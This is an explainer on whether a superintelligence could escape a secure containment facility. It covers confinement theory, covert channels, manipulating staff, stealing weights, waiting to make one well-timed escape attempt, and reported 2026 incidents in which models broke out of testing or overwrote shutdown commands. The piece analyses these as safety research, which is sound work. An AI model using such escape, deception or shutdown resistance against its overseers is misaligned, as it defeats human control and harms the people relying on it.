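# Could a superintelligence escape a highly secure containment facility?

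## What is a containment perimeter, and what counts as an escape?

AI containment means running an AI system inside barriers so that its operators can decide what it can reach and what may come out. Some writers call it boxing or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses all three terms interchangeably. Developers routinely contain ordinary AI systems, mostly to stop untested programs from causing damage. A superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be harder to contain. As far as anyone knows, none exists. Researchers have argued for decades over whether any facility could hold one, and some of the confusion comes from the word "escape", which can mean anything from a program reaching a forbidden website to a program that nobody can switch off.

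Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent is a model that uses tools to take actions over many steps. It might run a program, read the result and try something else, sometimes for hours. Each tool lets the model affect something outside the conversation, and somebody has to decide what it may affect. The explainer *AI escaped its sandbox*, from August 2026, starts with the difference between chatbots and agents because readers who have used only chatbots find it hard to picture what an agent's "escape" involves.

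### The layers of a perimeter

The perimeter is all the barriers around an AI system taken together: software, network, building, staff, and rules on what may leave.

The software layer is the one the system interacts with directly. It is usually a sandbox, a restricted computing environment designed to keep the model's actions from having any effect outside it. A sandbox may rely on the rules of a programming language, on the operating system, or on a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of known security flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years. This is weak evidence about any particular product today, but it explains why nobody proposes to contain a superintelligence with a sandbox alone.

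The next part of the perimeter is the network. Large models run on many machines that must exchange data, so the natural design is a cluster inside one data centre with no connection beyond it. This absence of any network connection to the outside world is called an air gap. The building adds locks and guards, and perhaps shielding against stray radio signals. It may also be in a very remote place.

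The staff are also a layer of containment, though they can be a way through it. A gatekeeper is a person who can let the system or its output out. Very few people need to deal with a contained AI directly, so an operator can screen and train them with unusual care. But those people would face whatever trickery the system was capable of. Babcock and colleagues also raise the older risks of outside spies and of an employee releasing the system on purpose for ideological reasons.

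The last part of the perimeter is the rules on output, which can range from allowing the system to answer only a few yes-or-no questions to having operators read whatever it writes.

A stricter perimeter costs more and makes the system inside it less useful. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), an earlier paper by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, sorts containment measures by how much they burden development and use. Light measures take a developer no more effort than adopting a software library. Medium ones noticeably slow the system or its development, and heavy ones severely limit what anyone can do with it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as able as a human at most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.) The researchers want the measures layered so that the system must defeat the inner layers before it can reach an outer one. Alarms called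 tripwires would shut the system down if it got through any layer. They hope this will prevent any single flaw from defeating the containment.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists identified the central difficulty of containment long before anyone had an AI worth confining. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who wants to use a program that someone else wrote and that the customer does not trust. A tax program, for example, needs to see the customer's income to do its job. Methods available at the time could stop such a program from reading or changing anything else on the machine, but they could not stop it from secretly passing the income figures to its author. A leak is worse than a wrong answer in one respect, because it generally leaves the customer with no evidence that anything went wrong.

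The problem is to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except the customer who called it. Lampson sorted the ways it might leak information into three groups. Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can later read, such as a file. Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill. The program's owner has to see the bill to collect the money, and a program designed to leak could encode a little of the customer's data in the amount. Covert channels are paths that the designers never meant to carry information. For example, a program that does more work at some moments than at others changes the speed of the whole machine, and another program can detect the change. Lampson pointed out that if this effect is not zero, however small, information theory guarantees that some code will get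 a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

Lampson then looked for rules that would close all three. The simplest is total isolation, under which the confined program may not call any other program. This works, but he called it quite impractical, because even ordinary reading and writing of data requires help from the supervisor, the part of the system that manages everything else. A weaker rule, transitivity, lets the confined program call other programs if each of them is either confined as well or trusted. The trusted supervisor must then block every leak itself. For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines in advance everything that goes into them. For example, the customer works out the bill beforehand, as with a purchase order. Under a matching rule, enforcement, the supervisor must hold the program to what the customer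 specified, if necessary by slowing it down or adding meaningless activity.

Lampson thought this could succeed, and argued that the number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite." But he also wrote that there was unlikely to be any rigorous way to find all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity. He treated his own examples as a complete list because he could think of no others. Full enforcement might also be expensive, and for customers who could tolerate some leakage, he suggested limiting how much a covert channel could carry instead of closing it. Two years later, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner took the view that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

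The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the container papers with two others, has since applied the same scheme to AI. In *The AI containment problem*, he restates Lampson's four rules, gives a text terminal as an example of a legitimate channel, and doubts that the rules could confine an advanced AI securely for long. Containing an AI may be easier than containing Lampson's program in one respect, because the program has an accomplice outside who knows where to look and how to read the message, and an AI may have nobody. It is harder in another respect. Masking works for a bill because the customer can calculate the right amount without the program's help, but nobody can do that for a superintelligence's answers. An operator who knew in advance what it ought to write would have no reason to ask, so Lampson's rules leave the legitimate channel open.

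### What an AI container has to guarantee

Lampson wanted to stop leaks. A laboratory that tests an unfamiliar AI must do that and also be able to trust its test results. Babcock and colleagues give the example of a system trained to get the highest possible score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them rewrite the score directly. A capable enough system would find such bugs too, and would treat them like any other feature of its environment. If other bugs gave it access to the computer running the game, and a still higher score, it would have left two restricted environments without having escape as a goal. The researchers would want to test for this tendency, but running the test would give the system an opportunity to do harm.

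They ask six things of a container:

- It should prevent unintended inputs and outputs. The obvious one is internet access; others are radio interference, remnants of deleted files, and anything the system could store in one test and find again in the next.
- It should protect the logs and debugging information, so that a researcher who inspects the system sees the computation that took place and not a version the system chose to show.
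- It should make checks reliable. The system should be unable to remove its tripwires or to study them in detail.
- It should make runs reproducible: the same system with the same inputs should do the same thing again, so that people can examine odd behaviour at leisure.
- It should allow a secure reset, returning the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- It should keep tests apart, so that two experiments on the same equipment cannot pass messages to each other.

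Preventing stray channels and keeping tests apart restate Lampson's concerns. The other four concern whether the people outside can trust what they see and clean up afterwards. Babcock and colleagues therefore say that an air gap is not enough. Disconnecting a system from outside networks leaves it fewer ways out, but it could still falsify its own logs or leave something behind in the hardware. They add that the container must remain secure even if the system turns out to be much more intelligent than anyone expected, since one purpose of the test is to find out how intelligent it is.

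No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, though the three researchers believed that one could build a container that did, mostly from existing parts. The reproducibility requirement is now hard to meet for agents that work on live websites, because the sites change between runs and nobody can repeat the inputs. The requirement to keep tests separate, however, looks more useful now than it probably did in 2016, when few people were running hundreds of agents side by side.

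Red-teaming a system means making authorised attacks on it to find its weaknesses. To test a container, Babcock and colleagues suggested putting a security researcher in the AI's position and seeing what that person could do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

### Four outcomes under one word

A breach is any unauthorised crossing of the perimeter by the system, its messages or its weights. An escape is a breach after which the system runs or acts where its operators cannot stop it. Most imaginable breaches are not escapes, and a contained AI can also affect the world without a breach.

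A system can also influence people through its permitted output. It writes a report, an authorized person reads it, and that person then acts differently, even though every barrier has held. This might be the most important case for a superintelligence, because good advice and manipulation pass through the same channel, and operators who build the facility to get the advice cannot close that channel.

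An agent breaches containment when it accesses an outside network without authorisation. For example, it might send a request from its sandbox to a computer on the internet, and perhaps take control of that computer. But the model still runs on its operators' machines, so they can shut it down if they notice. Doing so also stops its activity elsewhere, unless it has left behind programs that run without it.

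Copying the AI's weights out of the facility creates a second system that the operators don't control and can't stop by switching off the original. A human thief could make the copy without the AI doing anything. The copy can't run until a person or program loads it onto enough suitable hardware, which is a real obstacle for the largest models.

In the last outcome, the system is running and its operators cannot stop it. Stealing the weights is the obvious way to get there, but the four outcomes don't have to happen in order. For example, a persuaded employee could carry the weights out of the building even if nobody had ever breached its network.

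*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is unauthorised access to somebody else's systems, and breaking out is leaving the environment that the developers set. Both have occurred, while full escape and insider infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby." A single incident can involve both breaking out and breaking in. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of internal testing and into the systems of outside companies. These were serious breaches, but by the definition used here they were escapes only if the operators had lost the power to stop the models, and Sourbut still classes full escape as hypothetical. Insider infiltration is a danger from a system that already has a place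 inside an organisation, so a perimeter that faces outward offers little protection against it.

None of these definitions mentions what the system wanted. A security expert in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* correctly objected in July that inadequate containment does not show that an AI independently chose to escape, but the perimeter has still failed and the operator has to repair it either way. The repair depends on the cause. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, separates cases where models exploited a flaw in a trusted service connected to their sandbox, while the sandbox itself held, from cases where testers had left models an internet connection by mistake.

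### From thought experiment to laboratory

The statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, on the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers mostly doubted that condition. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge held that confinement was "intrinsically impractical" in the long run, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil held that nobody can control intelligence at all. The proposal to isolate a powerful AI except for limited contact with a human became known as "AI boxing". LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, divides the problem into stopping the AI from acting on the world and stopping it from talking its way out. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to test the second in role-played experiments. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide public in 2014 and discussed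 tripwires. Babcock and colleagues then tried to turn containment into ordinary security engineering. They agreed with Vinge that it is no lasting solution, but wanted it as a tool for testing systems until researchers could make them safe by other means. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a Harvard researcher recalls that even in 2025 some people dismissed work on stronger sandboxes as a defence against science fiction. By then the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, were already routinely running agents in sandboxes. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how, after the incidents of 2026, warnings that had circulated among specialists reached the broader public, together with calls to slow AI development down.

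## Why might a superintelligence be harder to hold than any human prisoner?

The case against containment is older than the incidents of 2026 and does not depend on them. Philosophers and computer scientists put it together piecemeal, mostly by asking what a mind much cleverer than its guards could do, and it has no official version. It comes down to five premises:

1. The system has a reason to want out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats this as a leading statement of the idea, and disputes it.
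2. A useful system must send something out. The philosopher David Chalmers described a "leakproof singularity", in which advanced AI develops inside a simulated world that nothing can leave. He judged it impossible or at least pointless, because even watching such a world lets information out of it. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, took up Chalmers's problem and proposed a protocol that might delay the harm.
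3. People build the perimeter, so it has flaws they do not know of. Yampolskiy has pressed this point hardest. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his position, a permanent guarantee of safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs, and to stay that way for a hundred years or more.
4. The system finds flaws, or influences people, better than its designers can foresee. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is blunt about the staff: Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* quotes his remark that "Human beings are not secure systems".
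5. One success may be irreversible. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put this at the centre of their 2025 book. In the extract that appears in Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, engineers can test their ideas only while the AI is too weak to kill everyone, and the ideas must then work on the first try once it is strong enough.

These premises support a judgement about how likely a breach is, but they do not prove that one will happen. A system could have a reason to leave and never act on it, and a perimeter could have many flaws, none of which leads outside. The judgement depends on some of the premises much more than on others.

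### Where the weight falls

An AI can hardly be useful unless it sends something out. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people could stop an AI from affecting the world by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them, but then it could not cure diseases. Suppose instead that it may talk to one person, Alice, who builds the inventions it describes. She will have to carry out many steps that she does not fully understand, so the AI can in effect act on the world through her. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people mistake this for a point about manipulation, when it holds even if Alice is not gullible.

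*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reaches a milder conclusion about systems that only answer questions. People would still be vulnerable to traps and social engineering, and might come to depend on the answers, but such a system is safer than a general AI without the restriction.

It is nearly as safe to assume that a facility has unknown flaws, but these don't by themselves make an escape likely. Bank vaults have flaws that their builders don't know about, and most vaults keep their contents. Irreversibility makes an escape more serious but not more likely. A motive is not strictly necessary, as the Super Mario example showed, though it greatly affects what kind of breach to expect. A flaw leads to a breach only if the system finds it and can use it, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that a superintelligence would find flaws its designers could not foresee.

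Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, called an agent cognitively uncontainable in some domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, although the novice knows it will not overturn the table. The version of the article on Arbital, a site for explanatory essays, explains why using Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, generalised the point, arguing that even people who know a smarter system's goals cannot consistently predict its specific actions, though their statistical predictions may still beat chance.

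A companion article, *strong uncontainability*, goes further and describes a strongly uncontainable agent, which has plans that its guards could read in full without recognising that they would succeed. Similarly, someone from the tenth century, asked how to cool a house, might suggest building it somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room, but not an air conditioner. Even with the exact blueprint for one, they would not expect it to work, because they do not know how pressure relates to temperature.

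### A thousand attempts, or one

Some people reach the same conclusion by simple arithmetic. Suppose that each attempt to get through the perimeter succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one does not change the odds of the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

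1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a perimeter stops 999 of every 1,000 escape attempts, the chance that it stops 1,000 attempts in a row is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one breach. To keep that risk below 1%, the designers would need to reduce the failure rate to about one in 100,000 attempts. Software can make a thousand attempts quickly, and more systems mean more attempts. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025), which proposes keeping many superintelligences in separate boxes, lists the higher overall risk of at least one escape among its limitations.

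The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is a poor assumption here. p may instead express the builders' doubt about whether a wall has a hole in it at all. If there is a 0.1% chance of a hole, and the first attempt would find any hole there was, the next 999 attempts add nothing and the risk stays at 0.1%. The formula also assumes that nobody stops the attempts. If the operators notice one failed attempt in ten and shut the system down for good when they do, it will make about ten attempts on average, and its chance of ever getting out falls from 63% to about 1%.

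Alarms of this sort work well against an attacker who tries things at random, but they also give a clever one a reason to wait. If the system gains G by getting out and loses C by getting caught, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success exceeds C/(C + G). If C is 99 times G, the system should do nothing until it is 99% sure. For months or years it makes no attempts, so n is zero. Then it makes one, with p close to 1. Using the formula with a p estimated from the careless attempts of weaker systems would overestimate the risk during the quiet period and badly underestimate it at the end.

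Good behavior in containment may not show that a superintelligence can be trusted with more power. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky points out that lending a person ten dollars does not show whether they can be trusted with a billion, even if they are no cleverer than before, because they can think about when stealing is worthwhile. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to judge his daughters before they held any power over him. However, *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* accepts that an AI might act on a 10% chance of success rather than wait, if it expected more powerful AIs to come along and thought this was its best opportunity. It could also misjudge its odds.

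A superintelligence's ability to wait for a single good attempt would matter less if the operators could recover from that attempt. Yudkowsky's example of failed recovery is Viking 1, a probe that landed on Mars in 1976 with a radio link for software updates. In 1982 its engineers sent an update meant to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The probe could then receive no further updates, including one that would have fixed the mistake. A facility's operators could similarly lose the use of their alarms and off-switches if the system can interfere with them. But most breaches would leave the off-switch working, so the premise that failure is irreversible applies fully only to escapes. Commenters on the essay also objected that few people deny there will be a first critical try. They disagree with Yudkowsky about how much experience with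 weaker systems will carry over to it, and his historical examples can't measure that for AI.

### What the prison comparison gets right

Prisons usually manage to hold people who are cleverer than their guards, even though prisoners often outnumber guards. Many less clever guards can restrain one clever prisoner, and a wall can hold him however persuasive he is. Some of the guards can be machines. The authorities can also test each gate separately before they rely on the whole building.

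A human guard can imagine most of what even the cleverest human prisoner might try, but a superintelligence might try things no guard would think of. Prison builders have also had centuries of escapes to learn from, almost none of them disastrous for anyone outside. The builders of the first facility for a superintelligence would have no such history.

The largest difference is probably that a facility for a superintelligence exists to get work out of it, while a prison can run without anything from its prisoners. To justify the cost of the facility, its operators might have to build machines that the superintelligence designed, and the people who receive its work may not be able to check it. The prison comparison is therefore strongest for a superintelligence that nobody wants to use.

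A superintelligence would be far more capable than any human prisoner, but its jailers would also have powers that no jailer of humans has had. They could pause it in mid-thought, return it to an earlier state, or run the same week again to see whether it behaves differently, provided that their container met the requirements for reproducible runs and secure resets that Babcock and colleagues set out.

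### What intelligence cannot speed up

A prison can hold a genius because intelligence alone cannot get anyone through a wall. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, develops this into a general objection. A system's effect on the world depends on its intelligence, its knowledge, and its control, meaning the actions it can carry out. Without knowledge and control, intelligence can do little. Archimedes was brilliant, but he could not have produced the theory of relativity because it depended on mathematics and measurements that came two thousand years later.

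Luuk tests the idea with a simulated search. At each step, an agent picks a hypothesis to test from a pool in which a fraction r are productive, meaning they would lead to progress. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random, so its chance of choosing a productive hypothesis is β + (1 − β)r. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 chooses a productive one 91% of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the first makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. This advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but it never exceeds the ratio of the two β values, which here is nine.

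In this model, intelligence reduces the number of wasted tests but does not make any test shorter. Even an agent that chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish in the simulated physical world, where each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 in the digital one, where each took one. Luuk then added steps that required outside authorisation. In the digital setting, these cut a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because an agent that wastes no time on bad ideas spends most of its time waiting for permission.

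The ceiling comes partly from how the simulation was set up. β cannot exceed 1, Luuk chose 0.9 to represent superintelligence, and all the agents choose from the same kind of pool of options. The disputed claim is that a superintelligence would have options outside anyone else's pool. Luuk says that the simulation illustrates the theory and does not describe real AI systems. It also addresses the prediction that an AI could quickly gain catastrophic power through new physical technology, whereas a breach might need no new technology.

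Still, the objection casts doubt on the air conditioner example. Its inventors had the same kind of brain as people in the tenth century, but they could build it because others had spent centuries doing experiments, which a system in a sealed room could not do. According to Luuk, Bostrom answers that a superintelligence might work out a great deal from very little evidence, so nobody should rely on keeping it ignorant. Luuk replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not know it was real until they detected it in 2012.

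Luuk concedes that in purely digital settings, experiments run at the speed of the computer, without physical delays. The sandbox, the innermost layer of a perimeter, is such a setting. The objection is therefore weakest at the first barrier the system would meet, and gets stronger where the next step requires a person to turn a key or a machine to move something.

### Flaws and methods that nobody can point to

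Most confident predictions of escape assume what Luuk calls the Universal Exploitability Premise, which holds that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to critical authority and that a superintelligence will find it. If the premise is true, barriers will eventually fail and only the AI's own goals can protect anyone. Luuk argues that the premise does not follow from superintelligence. The system would have to find such a flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do so depends on the facility.

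No amount of intelligence can find a flaw that does not exist. Arbital gives the example of noughts and crosses, a game small enough to search completely, where a perfect player can only draw with a person who knows the basic strategy. *Strong uncontainability* adds that even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Yampolskiy's point about bugs does not prove that an escape route exists, because all complex software could have bugs without any particular perimeter having one that leads outside. And a facility used for six months of tests only has to hold for those six months.

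However, a perimeter is much less like noughts and crosses than its designers might wish. It includes people, hardware and supplies from outside, and every computer sits in a physical world far more complicated than any game. Designers can also know about a gap and misjudge it. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky recalls that France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, and deliberately left the Ardennes forest less protected. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days to cross it, and probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. The Germans crossed faster than that. The plan failed because of a wrong assumption about time, in a place that everyone had on the map. (Whether any general method could certify a program as safe is a separate, mathematical question, which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence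 Cannot be Contained*, answer in the negative.)

It is also hard to see what evidence could count against the claim that a superintelligence would escape by methods no one can foresee. If a perimeter withstands every attack people can devise, a believer can answer that a superintelligence would devise another. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint about the wider case for AI catastrophe, and says that Yudkowsky and Soares's book is not filled with the evidence its title would lead one to expect. A review in Lawfare also calls the book's central thesis unproven, and says the book leaves open, among other questions, whether a misaligned AI would succeed against humanity.

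The idea has some testable content. A novice who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win, and a long record of games between strong and weak players supports that prediction. No such record exists for superintelligences and well-built facilities. The remaining argument is that earlier generations were wrong about what was possible, and the present one may be too. This is a good reason to distrust anyone's estimate, including an estimate that escape is nearly certain. *strong uncontainability* leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence in containing an AI, in a sandbox with no rich output channel and under the best conditions, is closer to 20% or to 80%.

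### A system with no wish to leave

All of this may not matter if the system does not try to escape. Bostrom infers what an agent will do from what would be useful to it, and Thorstad objects to that inference. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Predicting catastrophe also requires showing that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim.

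In 2021, the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise part of Bostrom's case. In their model, an agent moves between states, some of which carry rewards, and shutdown is a state with no exit. If the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour a state that leads to several others as favour shutdown, because a high reward can fall on any of those others. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the rewards it actually has, and that we can learn little about what it will do from the shuffled versions. He also shows that the result is easy to reverse. If the shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can do nothing but count sheep, the same theorem implies that most shuffles favour going to Dreamland and staying there.

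Others take a middle position. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a version of the convergence argument but concedes that it yields "an incentive, not a prediction". In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, if a system could leave its box safely and return whenever it liked, leaving would preserve all its options and add new ones. If trying to leave might get it shut down, whether leaving or staying gives it more power depends on its goals. Tarsney expects the convergence argument to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is the case that worries people about superintelligence.

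The sceptics' arguments only partly answer the concern about containment. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, but leaving a sandbox takes far less ambition than that. Babcock and colleagues had such modest motives in mind when they warned that some natural goal systems would give an AI incentives to tamper with its tests or copy itself onto the internet.

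Experiments on existing models do not settle the question. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review that compares research on AI "scheming" to earlier attempts to teach apes language, describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them midway to shut down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, sometimes even after explicit instructions not to. This shows that a model can resist shutdown without being trained to value survival, but the models might only have been trying to finish the problems.

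A system that crosses barriers only in the course of its work has no reason to hide its attempts or wait for a better moment. It will fail often and visibly, so its operators can catch it early and fix the weaknesses it found. But a system that wants to leave may give them no failed attempts to learn from.

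## Is perfect containment impossible in principle?

Operators who cannot count on learning from failed attempts would want to know before running a system whether it will do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer that question correctly for every system. In a press release about the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society said that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible". The proof is sound, but it supports a much weaker claim.

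### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. For example, a program could go through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, there is no such number and the program never stops, but nobody has proved the conjecture. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses this example and notes that no counterexample is known below 4 × 10^18. Anyone with a general method for telling whether programs stop could settle the conjecture by applying it to this program.

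Running the program can show that it stops, but not that it runs forever, because a program still running after a year might stop tomorrow. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Suppose that somebody had written a program, Halt, that takes any program and any input and always returns the right answer, "stops" or "runs forever". Halt could then be used in a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. Contrary goes into an endless loop if Halt returns "stops", and stops at once if Halt returns "runs forever".

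When Contrary receives its own text as input, it runs forever if Halt returns "stops" and stops if Halt returns "runs forever". Halt is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no program can answer it correctly in every case.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues carry this over to harm by a reduction, which means showing that a solution to a new problem would also solve an old one that has no solution. Imagine a checker that reads any program, together with its input, and always returns a correct verdict on whether running it would harm people. The argument then goes as follows:

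1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something that harms people.
3. T runs in isolation and cannot hurt anyone by itself, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops on I.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. A verdict of "harmful" means that T stops, and a verdict of "harmless" means that T runs forever.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can, so the checker cannot exist.

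To extend the result from programs in general to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that a superintelligence is general enough to simulate any program, that the world it takes as input can contain any program, and that it can take at least one harmful action. No procedure could then correctly judge what it would do in every possible situation. HaltHarm is one short program, and only its inputs, T and I, vary. A checker can therefore fail on a single, fixed system if nobody restricts what that system may encounter.

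Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a certain property in their behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has that property. In their second result, Alfonseca and colleagues count displaying superintelligence as such a property, and conclude that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. But nobody needs a test that works on every possible program to notice that a particular machine outperforms the best experts in every field. A machine might hide its abilities, but that would be a problem even if Rice's theorem were false.

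### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single procedure that judges every program, always finishes and never makes a mistake. In their 2021 paper, Alfonseca and colleagues concede that an approximate checker could have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The version they posted in 2016 had the same proof but not this concession. The concession is a large one, because most engineers would accept such an error rate, provided that the errors did not fall on the one program that mattered.

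People can also prove particular programs safe. The main published criticism, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, anyone can predict what a program will do if it just prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. Even Yampolskiy, who thinks that powerful AI cannot be contained, wrote in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the impossibility proof succeeds "but only for arbitrary programs".

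Alfonseca and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to CSER. They anticipated the objection in their paper, arguing that verification works only for restricted kinds of program and input, while a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty has to take the whole world as input. Motherboard, a technology magazine, had raised a similar objection to the preprint, and Alfonseca answered by email that it would not be feasible to make sure a superintelligent AI never harmed anyone. This was a statement of belief that went beyond what the theorem shows.

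The paper also uses an example to argue that the problem is hard in practice. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, among simple abstract machines of the same size. People can identify the busy beaver of a given size, but the method they need grows more complex without limit as the size increases. When the paper appeared, about 40 machines with only five internal states were still unresolved, and a superintelligence would be far more complicated than those. Volunteers have since settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The example also relies on the most awkward machines of their size, which engineers have no reason to build.

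CSER's second objection is that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This seems hard to reconcile with the agents of 2026, which routinely write and run new programs. The objection is stronger if the restriction applies instead to what the surrounding system will run. A checker could reject any program it cannot prove safe, so its mistakes would make the AI less useful but not less safe.

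Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act when there is not. A computer sealed in concrete, which most people would call contained, would not meet this definition because the concrete blocks harmless actions too.

The theorem is therefore about predicting harm, which physical isolation does not require. Removing a cable blocks every message it would have carried, whatever the content. The third step of the proof even assumes that a program cut off from the world cannot hurt anyone. The Max Planck Society's release likewise describes disconnection as a separate option. In a real facility, the theorem matters only where somebody must decide whether to let a program or message through based on its content.

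### When the program is written to defeat its checker

Pérez-Acle studies how a checker decides whether to run programs submitted by an AI assistant. The checker reads each program first. If the rule forbids some action, the checker can eventually confirm any violation by running the program until the violation occurs, but no method can clear every program that obeys the rule. A rule that the program's output must not depend on a secret is harder to check, because no method can confirm every leak or clear every program that doesn't leak. Two runs with different secrets may have matched so far and differ later, and a run that has stopped producing output may still produce more.

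A checker can still work from a list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The Linux operating system already does this for small extension programs, through a mechanism called eBPF. It admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe. Pérez-Acle measured this over-rejection on small artificial models, using the crudest possible lists. As the models grew from three states to five, the share of permissible models that the list admitted fell from 72% to 47% for the forbidden-action rule and from 35% to 11% for secrecy.

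Real computers have finite memory and operators can set time limits, so all these questions are decidable in principle, but this is of limited practical help. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, and 300 bits give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even under a time limit, a program can run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker that is always right must take roughly the whole time limit on such a program, so it can't be much faster than running the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action.

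How often this matters depends on who writes the programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions each. About 1.6% broke the forbidden-action rule, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught every violation among those whose behaviour could be settled. But when Pérez-Acle built programs to defeat particular checkers, all seven checkers that used less than the full time limit failed at every limit tried. Random programs don't represent the work of an AI system well, and a superintelligence that wanted to escape would be able to write programs designed to defeat a checker. It could not get past a checker that correctly refuses every program not proved safe, but that checker would also have to refuse a great deal of useful work the superintelligence could submit.

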